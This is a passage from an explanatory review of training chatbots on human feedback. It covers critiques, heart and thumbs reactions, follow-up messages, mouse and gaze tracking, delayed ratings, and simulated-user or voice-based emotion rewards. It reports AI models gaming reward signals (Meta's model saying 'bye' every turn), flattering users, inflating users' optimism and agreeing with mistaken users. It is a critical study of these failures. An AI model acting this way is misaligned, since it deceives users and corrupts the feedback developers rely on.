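They therefore changed the reward for training graders. A wrong choice earned 0 and a right choice earned 1, plus a bonus if the grader's critique made mostly the same main points as the human one. For a grader with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4% (the paper prints 64.8%, but that does not match its seven individual results). They then trained one model with this grader and another with a grader rewarded only for its choices. AI judges preferred the first model's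 answers in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%. Human critiques therefore seem to help, although AI judges again measured the final result.

### Letting people correct the model's inferences

The critic can also respond to what a model has inferred about them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) introduces a preference model that presents its inferences in plain language for people to edit. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and groups the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use the results to find the matching direction in the options' numerical representations. A short list of weights θ, one for each dimension, represents a person's preferences.

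After each choice, the person sees the three inferences that the choice most strongly suggests, for example that they love emotionally deep films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its level on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". Averaging these edits gives a second set of weights, θ̄. The model then chooses θ to minimise

loss on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

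The middle term keeps the weights small, and μ sets how strongly the edits pull on the result.

The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Without any edits, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Keeping or removing inferences added a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films (−0.7). Changing levels added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

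Participants preferred the edited profile in all four cases, including the one where editing did not improve prediction. A developer who judged the method by user satisfaction would have counted that case as a success. People may like a profile because they helped write it, or because it describes how they want to choose rather than how they actually choose.

The researchers built dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness and emotional resonance, but did not test the method with people judging such answers. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

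### Cost

Detailed feedback is not always slower to collect. Wu and colleagues found that marking faults and comparing answers both took about six minutes per question, although the comparison task covered four answers and the marking task only one. Free text is more expensive. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on a dataset with 5,000 training posts and on human evaluations. For each post, annotators made a comparison and wrote a critique and an ideal summary.

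For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five annotators wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words on each answer. Others then edited the answers, but at first many of them ignored the critiques and followed their own opinions. The researchers kept the three critiques whose ratings agreed most, and dropped cases where even these differed widely, because they thought outliers were usually mistakes. This filtering makes the data more consistent but may remove real differences in what people find helpful.

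Ye and Benton counted their savings in expert samples, each with a long critique. They did not test how far the same expert time would go on simple comparisons, so their savings do not show whether critiques are worth the time. Developers can reduce this time by collecting critiques for only some of the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an additional model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed. On held-out examples similar to the training data, this worked about as well as having critiques for everything, as long as they kept updating the additional model. Giving the bonus only where critiques existed was worse than not using critiques at all. Developers could also use the reasons that some preference datasets already include, or users' corrections in ordinary conversation.

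### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

People often do not know why they chose something. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with chatbot answers. Fifty people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

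This is strong evidence that an explanation written after a choice may not describe what caused it. However, the swap may partly have tested memory, since participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of their explanations did fit their original choice. The problem is less serious for critiques of an answer than for explanations of a choice. If an annotator writes that a condolence message assumes the reader is religious, a developer can check the message, whatever made the annotator dislike it. But annotators can be wrong about the answer too, as the Lucifer example shows. Developers can test whether stated reasons are useful by checking whether they help predict the person's later choices, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did.

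### Corrections that spread too far

A written correction rarely specifies all the situations it applies to. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss. A model trained on this request may also stop using emojis in messages to friends. With earlier methods, the better a model followed such feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour changed elsewhere.

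To solve this, the researchers have GPT-4 write prompts where the correction applies and similar prompts where it does not, then add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. On the relevant prompts, the model learns to prefer an answer revised to follow the correction over its original answer. On all the others, it learns to keep giving its original answer. Compared with putting the correction in the prompt, this reduced unwanted changes by 30%, and the model followed the correction about equally well.

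The method depends on GPT-4 correctly inferring where the correction should apply. For emails to a boss, this is fairly clear. But if a grieving user objects to a religious condolence, they might want no religious language at all, want none unless they mention their faith first, or only dislike that particular phrase. A wrong inference will lead the model to apply the correction consistently in the wrong places, and only the user knows which they meant.

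## Users' reactions as a training signal

Written feedback is expensive, but people who use a chatbot react to its answers anyway. They copy an answer into a document, rephrase the question, complain or close the window. Researchers call this implicit feedback, meaning that they infer the user's opinion from behaviour instead of asking for it. A thumbs-up or a heart emoji is explicit feedback, because the user presses it to express an opinion, though it takes less effort than a comparison or a critique. Some researchers call emoji reactions implicit as well.

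A heart usually means approval, but very few users leave one. Other behaviour, such as copying a reply, is more common but harder to interpret. A user might copy a condolence message because it is good, or to show a friend how tactless it is.

### Silence and self-selection

Both kinds of feedback have the same two statistical problems. First, silence doesn't necessarily mean disapproval. A mourner who puts the phone down without reacting leaves the same record whether the reply felt comforting or cold. Second, the conversations in which people react are not typical. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, that thumbs ratings come from a different mix of conversations than ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic ones.

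Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat this as a problem of missing data. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act:

copied = liked × inclined to act

Each term is 0 or 1. Two small networks estimate, for each prompt and answer, the chance p that the user liked the answer and the chance t that they were inclined to act. If the user did not copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

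p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose the chance that a user likes an answer, p, is 0.6 for both a factual answer and a conversational reply. The chance that they copy an answer they like, t, is 0.8 for the factual answer and 0.05 for the reply. If the user copies neither, the chance that they liked the factual answer falls from 60% to 23%, while the chance that they liked the reply falls only to 59%. The reward model trains on these probabilities, so it does not count every uncopied answer as a failure.

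Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of explicit ratings, hiding some of the labels to imitate users who do not react. On the safety dataset, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 75% for the best rival method and 55% for treating silence as disapproval. ImplicitRM's figure fell to 68% when the researchers ruled out users who like an answer but stay silent, and to 65% when they stopped it from learning which answers tend to draw a reaction.

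Whether the method would work on real logs is less clear, because they record only how often users copy an answer. The method assumes that this rate is p × t, where p is the share of users who like the answer and t is the share inclined to copy it. A copy rate of 3% could therefore mean that 60% of users like the answer and 5% are inclined to copy it, or that 5% like it and 60% are inclined to copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct. The method also lets t vary with the prompt and answer but not with the person, so if cheerful users react more often than reserved ones, the reward model will still learn mainly from the cheerful ones.

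### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has tested a simple form of explicit feedback on live users, the hearts they can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

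The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They over-sampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the data and labelled all messages without a heart as negative. This labelling is reasonable for predicting hearts, but it makes the score misleading as a measure of satisfaction. The classifier also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal, and it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

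Han and colleagues scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the rates at which users gave hearts in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so this result does not show that the scores stay accurate once a model is trained to maximise them.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, while the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

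| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so the gains were roughly 100 and 280 more hearts per million. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The larger gain is much more certain. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts.

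Most visibly, the tone of replies became more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. When a user said they were unhappy, the baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many closing questions. With the weight at 0.3, the model sometimes said "bye" on every turn. Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical sign-off. They report no visible reward hacking at 0.1, but in one of their examples, the model trained at that weight answers a greeting with "It was nice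 chatting with you" and wishes the user a wonderful day.

Satisfying conversations often include a goodbye, but the goodbye isn't what makes them satisfying. Lowering the weight on predicted hearts limits the damage but also loses most of the gain in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this to allow goodbyes at the natural end of a conversation and discourage them elsewhere, but they did not test it.

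### What users say next

Users often say in their next message what was wrong with the last answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another study from Meta, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a dataset of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. Follow-up messages therefore supply the negative examples missing from data on hearts and copying.

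Jin and colleagues turned the conversations into training data in two ways:

- **Rewrites.** The model revises its answer using the user's follow-up, and training teaches it to prefer the revision to the original.
- **Rewards based on history.** A language model summarises a user's past conversations as a short persona, for example someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a new request, and a reward model scores them with the persona in view. Training favours the best answer over the worst.

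The rewrite method also used personas. Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers, taking each user's history into account.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the user's follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites using the follow-up | 52.0% |
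| Rewards without a persona | 47.9% |
| Rewards with a persona | 51.3% |

Rewrites produced a gain of 19.5 points, but nearly 14 of those points also appeared when the model never saw the follow-up, so the feedback itself added about 6. The persona added about 3 points to the reward method. Ten people who judged 50 answers each preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons. These results support the overall improvement, but they don't show that users' feedback contributed to it.

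The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded those that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without filtering, the gain over the untrained model shrank to 2.5 points, so the method depends on an existing reward model to filter the feedback. The researchers also replaced the ChatGPT answers that users were responding to with ones from Llama, so some complaints may not have fitted the text they were paired with.

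Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten. The researchers had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who only pointed out where a solution went wrong, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

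The personas suggest that WildChat users prefer a very different tone from the Meta users who gave hearts. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, a language model inferred that 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9% preferred casual, friendly ones. The two groups may have wanted different things, since WildChat includes a lot of writing, analysis and coding, while hearts cluster in social conversations. A developer who used the tone that earns hearts in every reply would probably annoy many people who want help with work.

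A newer method learns from the follow-up without writing a new answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who complains, "I said YES or NO only". The method goes back over the original answer and calculates, for each word or piece of a word,

log (probability with the complaint in view / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.2), or about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. If the complaint raises the probability, the signal is positive. The same calculation applies when a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false. If the model abandons the correct answer when it sees the objection, training could teach it to avoid that answer before any user objects.

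### Mouse movements and gaze

Some signals come from users who write nothing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read chatbot answers. Their dataset contains 1,336 multi-turn questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about. In 695 of the tasks, they saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

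The researchers trained a classifier on features such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far they read. It predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a reward model that saw only the text and 50% for chance. The text helped little because all the answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors. Mouse data were more useful than gaze data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. Accuracy fell to 61% without mouse data and to 63% without gaze data.

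The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the examples they later used to test the classifier. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. The sample is also small and uneven, since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. Participants were paid to read and compare answers, whereas ordinary users may skim, get distracted or leave the window open.

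Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers on a ten-point scale. The text-based reward model improved answers by 0.12 points, and the classifier without gaze data improved them by 0.35. The full classifier, which included gaze data, predicted preferences best but improved answers by only 0.19, perhaps because the gaze data were noisy.

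Even a perfect recording of which parts of a reply held a user's attention would not show why they did. A grieving user might read one line three times because it comforted them or because it hurt. A developer would need other evidence, such as a follow-up message, to know which.

The privacy risk is considerable. The researchers had the workers' consent and did not store video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the more immediate concern because it needs no camera and a website can do it without the user noticing, whereas users who press a thumbs-up know they are giving the company information.

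### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how user approval can mislead a developer even after extensive testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

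The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward for predicted thumbs-up can make a model favor flattery even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00. OpenAI has not published its weights or any experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Meta's study is better evidence about cause because the weight on hearts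 was the only planned difference between its three models.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in a live test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The live tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so to some extent they measured the same kind of approval the model had been trained to get.

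After the rollback, OpenAI started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the live tests look good, and to giving more weight to the judgement of people who test the model by hand. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

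### Approval, satisfaction and interests

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer when they read it. Satisfaction over time is a better target because it reflects what they think after acting on the answer or learning more. It still differs from the user's interests, which also include harms and benefits they may never notice.

There is some evidence that people's opinions of a chatbot conversation change after it ends. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation afterward and again when a related email arrives. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described,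 then learned it had been repealed.

The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five qualities tested. The study had only eight participants, who mostly asked about homework, so it shows that the method can collect delayed opinions but is weak evidence about users in general. The repeated surveys may also have changed participants' answers. One participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how affirming the chatbot was.

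Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models on delayed judgements. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, so a model can get a high rating by making the user too optimistic. In their method, a simulated user acts on the advice, and the rater sees a simulated outcome before judging. The outcome is simulated separately from what the model said, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

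In a test of this, about 200 people looked for products that met a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, using shopping assistants trained on immediate or delayed feedback. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy, and buyers rated it again once they learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
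|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an ordinary live test would not have shown which assistant was better. This result is the strongest evidence here for delayed feedback, but a language model supplied all the feedback used in training, and the purchases were hypothetical. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a product either meets the requirement or does not. It is much harder to simulate how a mourner will feel about a reply a month after reading it.

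Companies could instead measure whether users come back. Han and colleagues mention retention as a possible future target, but caution that such long-term signals are harder to predict from particular replies. Training for retention can also reward dependence, because it would count people who return compulsively as satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found some people consulting Claude compulsively, including about whether to shower or eat first.

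The same study shows that users can be satisfied with conversations that may work against their interests. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. In more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs ratings, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour, selecting answers with this model did not much change how often the behaviour occurred.

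Where there were signs of actual harm, approval was well below average when people had, for example, sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. But approval was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users expressed continued belief. Asking for ratings again later would help with the regretted messages, but it would help with the false beliefs only if something had corrected them in the meantime.

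## Measuring and rewarding emotional tone

Users often approve of replies that do not benefit them, as the GPT-4o update showed. Some researchers have tried to score emotion more directly, from the words of a reply, the sound of a voice or the feelings of a simulated user. Such scores are hard to interpret, because a reply can sound warm without recognising what the user feels, and it can do both without helping.

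Suppose a user writes that their mother has died after a long illness and that they keep laughing at odd moments. A sympathetic reply sounds warm, but it may miss that the user feels relieved and is ashamed of it. A colder reply might identify both feelings. A third reply might identify them kindly and still not help, because the user needed company that evening.

Warmth of tone is the easiest of these to measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used a measure called SocioT Warmth. In its simplest form, it is

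warmth = log P(text after "The friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

P is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gives to the text. If the text is four times as likely after the first opening, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The formula does not include the user's message, so a delighted congratulation could score well as a reply to a mourner.

To test whether a system recognises a feeling, researchers need a label to compare its answer with, such as the emotion an actor was told to express. They need evidence from the user to test whether a reply helped.

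### A simulated user as the source of reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, tried to reward the effect of a whole conversation on the user's feelings. They work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and the name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. In their method, a language model plays the user:

1. A language model invents a persona and a background story about some personal problem. The story also sets out which kinds of reply will lift or lower the character's mood.
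2. The simulator receives a goal, which is to have a heart-to-heart talk, and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. There are eight of these, such as wanting advice, praise, deep empathy or an attentive listener.
3. The model in training replies. The simulator writes down what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the character feels about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
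4. The simulator writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the score.
5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 0 or 100, or when it hits a limit on the number of turns.

The reward for the conversation is

r = final emotion score / 100

In an invented example, the character's father died three weeks ago, and the character's hidden intention is to receive deep empathy rather than comfort. The score starts at 50. The model first suggests three ways of coping with grief, which the character finds brisk, and the score drops to 44. The model then says how hard this must be, and the score rises to 47. When the character mentions that friends have stopped asking about the death, the model replies that it must hurt to watch everyone else move on, and the score rises to 56. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.56. The first reply might have raised the score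 if the hidden intention had been to get practical advice. The model isn't given the intention, so it has to infer from the character's messages what kind of support to offer.

### What the training achieved

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another of Alibaba's small open models, on 500 scenarios. They compared two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with and without instructing the model to write out its reasoning before each reply. The score on the main test, the Sentient Benchmark, is the average final emotion score in 100 new scenarios. In the table, a success is a conversation that reached a score of 100, and a failure is one that ended below 10.

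| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

On emotional support, the best version improved by 66 points and came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time. In everyday chat, where the simulated user might only want to talk about a hobby, it improved by only 24 points, and 30% of its conversations still failed, compared with 11% for Gemini.

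The training had little effect on other abilities. The best version solved 76.6% of 500 mathematics problems, down from 77.8%, a difference of six problems. Its coding score rose from 26.7% to 28.0%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 70.4% to 68.6%.

### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER has no known answer to check its scores against, unlike a program that checks mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, scores how a reply changes a fictional person's mood, such as a drop of 6 points. A developer can read the model's stated reasons, which most reward models don't provide, but cannot check that 6 is right or that the mood should have dropped at all. The scores are therefore better described as "traceable" than "verifiable".

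RLVER's main test can't settle this, because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the test, with the same eight hidden intentions. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates some style of reply, the model can learn that style in training and then score well on the test by using it. Gao and colleagues could see over-optimisation in their experiment only because a separate model supplied the gold scores, and RLVER has no separate judge of the user's feelings.

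One experiment suggests that the simulator was fairly easy to please. The ordinary version may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses its hidden intention. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a stricter version that reveals less about itself and responds well only to replies that address its intention. With this version as the user, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Some drop was likely because the stricter test is harder for any model, but a model that had reliably learned to find out what people want should have lost less. A model trained with the stricter simulator scored even lower on the strict test, at 44.7, perhaps because a weak model rarely earned enough reward to learn from.

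The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 classify the support strategies in the model's replies. Under the best training set-up, the "deep empathy" category became about eight times as common. This is not clearly an improvement, because the category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life. One of the examples given to the classifier is a supporter who remembers crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. A language model can only invent such a memory, which would be a lie even if the user found it comforting.

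### Evidence from real people

The RLVER experiments involved no real users. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with ratings of the empathy in individual replies and with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about the quality of a relationship. This partly supports using the score to measure how empathetic a conversation is, but it doesn't show that a real user would feel better or that their life would go better.

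The distinction matters most for one of the eight hidden intentions, in which the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the model to agree. This intention appears in 66 of the 500 training scenarios, and the simulator rewards agreement whether or not the character was at fault. In another 132 scenarios, the character wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong, so the simulator rewards more challenging replies. The model therefore learns to flatter only the people who are looking for flattery.

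Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes an experiment on how such agreement affects people. Stanford researchers studied 2,405 participants and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. If asked for an emotion score at the end of the conversation, they would probably have given a high one.

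### What a voice adds

A text-based score can't capture pitch, pace or hesitation, which often show how someone feels when the words don't. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I just bumped into my ex", which a person might say in surprise or in sadness. Its benchmark for speech models consists of such sentences, each spoken in two contrasting ways that call for different replies, and covers emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. A system that ignores the voice will reply the same way to both recordings. It might score 5 out of 5 on one and 1 on the other, for an average of 3, and most existing speech models scored close to that.

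An automatic judge can make the same mistake. When Yang and colleagues used an audio language model to score the replies, it often inferred the speaker's feelings from the words. So they trained separate classifiers on recordings of the same sentences spoken in several styles, where the words don't reveal the right label. A text model then reads the transcripts, the labels and a description of the reply's tone, and scores the reply from 1 to 5. These scores correlated with human scores at 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the audio model's scores.

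Describing the reply with an emotion label, such as "happy" or "sad", worked less well than a free description of its tone (0.73 against 0.78, when the judge had the correct labels for the user's voice). A plausible reason is that "reassuring" and "apologetic" describe an attitude towards the listener, and the standard list of emotions doesn't include them.

The full judge was too slow for training, so the researchers used it to score 320,000 replies and trained a faster reward model on the results. They then trained Kimi-Audio, an open Chinese speech model, in two stages. Training on 100 hours of example conversations raised its average score from 2.35 to 3.96, and reinforcement learning raised it to 4.35 (the paper prints 4.38, but that does not match its six individual results). Part of the first gain came from fixing poor performance on recordings of real people, where Kimi-Audio had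 started below 1.4 while a system that ignored the voice altogether scored about 3.5. After both stages Kimi-Audio scored 4.2 on these recordings, so it had learned to use more than the words. Human raters also found an improvement, which is better evidence than scores from the training judge alone.

Reinforcement learning also reduced the need for examples. A model trained on 20 hours of examples and then with the reward did better than one trained on 100 hours of examples alone. This is useful because expressive recordings are expensive to make.

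Some of the benchmark's assumptions are questionable. When a child asks how to buy shares, it makes sense for the reply to mention a parent. But in another example, where a speaker asks for help choosing gym clothes, the reply suggests sports bras and leggings to a female voice and tank tops and shorts to a male one. Rewarding such replies teaches the model to act on a guess about the speaker that the speaker may not welcome.

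### Rewards for natural and human-like speech

*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on 11,630 pairs of spoken dialogues and holds back another 1,726 for testing. In 10,856 of the 13,356 pairs, one dialogue is a recording of people talking and the other is a synthetic version of the same words. In the remaining 2,500, both are synthetic, but one uses formal written language and the other has the fillers and fragments of ordinary speech. The model learns to score the human or informal version higher, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a text reward model.

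The reward model picked the intended dialogue in 96.7% of test pairs, compared with 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had chosen the intended answers in advance by assuming that people prefer the human or informal version. When people judged 20 randomly chosen pairs, they agreed with the intended answer only 77% of the time on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reward model follows the researchers' rule more closely than listeners do. A human voice can also be bored or impatient, so sounding human is a poor measure of how well a reply responds to someone's feelings. Lu and colleagues have not yet used the reward to train a dialogue model.

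In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a model's tone with a person's in the same situation. Using a corpus of about 300 hours of telephone conversations, they had a speech model say the same reply in ten different ways. They then used an emotion encoder, which turns a recording into a list of numbers, to measure how closely each version matched the original speaker's reply. The closest and least close versions became a training pair if they differed enough. The researchers used the resulting 21,600 pairs for direct preference optimization.

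Arora and colleagues then ranked five systems by how closely their speech matched the human emotion, with 1 as the best rank. The model's average rank improved from 2.29 to 1.98 when it trained only on the emotion pairs. When it also trained on pairs for the content, sound quality and clarity of its replies, its rank fell to 3.00, worse than at the start, even though its content and sound had improved. They suspect that the judge of content favoured safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. Adding an emotion reward to the others may therefore not bring a model's speech any closer to human emotion.

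### When warmer models become less accurate

Training for warmth can also affect what a model says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They had a language model rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content, then fine-tuned the five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

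The models answered factual questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories before and after this training. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but those can only describe particular models and conditions. An accompanying web page from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

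The researchers then added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship with the model or a mistaken belief.

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

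Accuracy fell most for sad or mistaken users, who are among those a warm model should help most. Users' anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Several controls make it likely that warmth was responsible. Training can damage a model's abilities, but the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 7.0 points. The most convincing control trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

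This is strong evidence that a change of style can affect accuracy, but it does not show that all warmth reduces accuracy. The researchers defined a warm style to include validating language as well as empathy and informality. The models may have learned to agree with mistaken users because the rewritten replies were more validating. If so, training on sympathetic replies that also correct the user might avoid the problem. All five models also date from 2024, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. The study did not use reinforcement learning, but Meta's experiment with heart reactions suggests a similar conflict, since helpfulness scores fell as the tone became bubblier.

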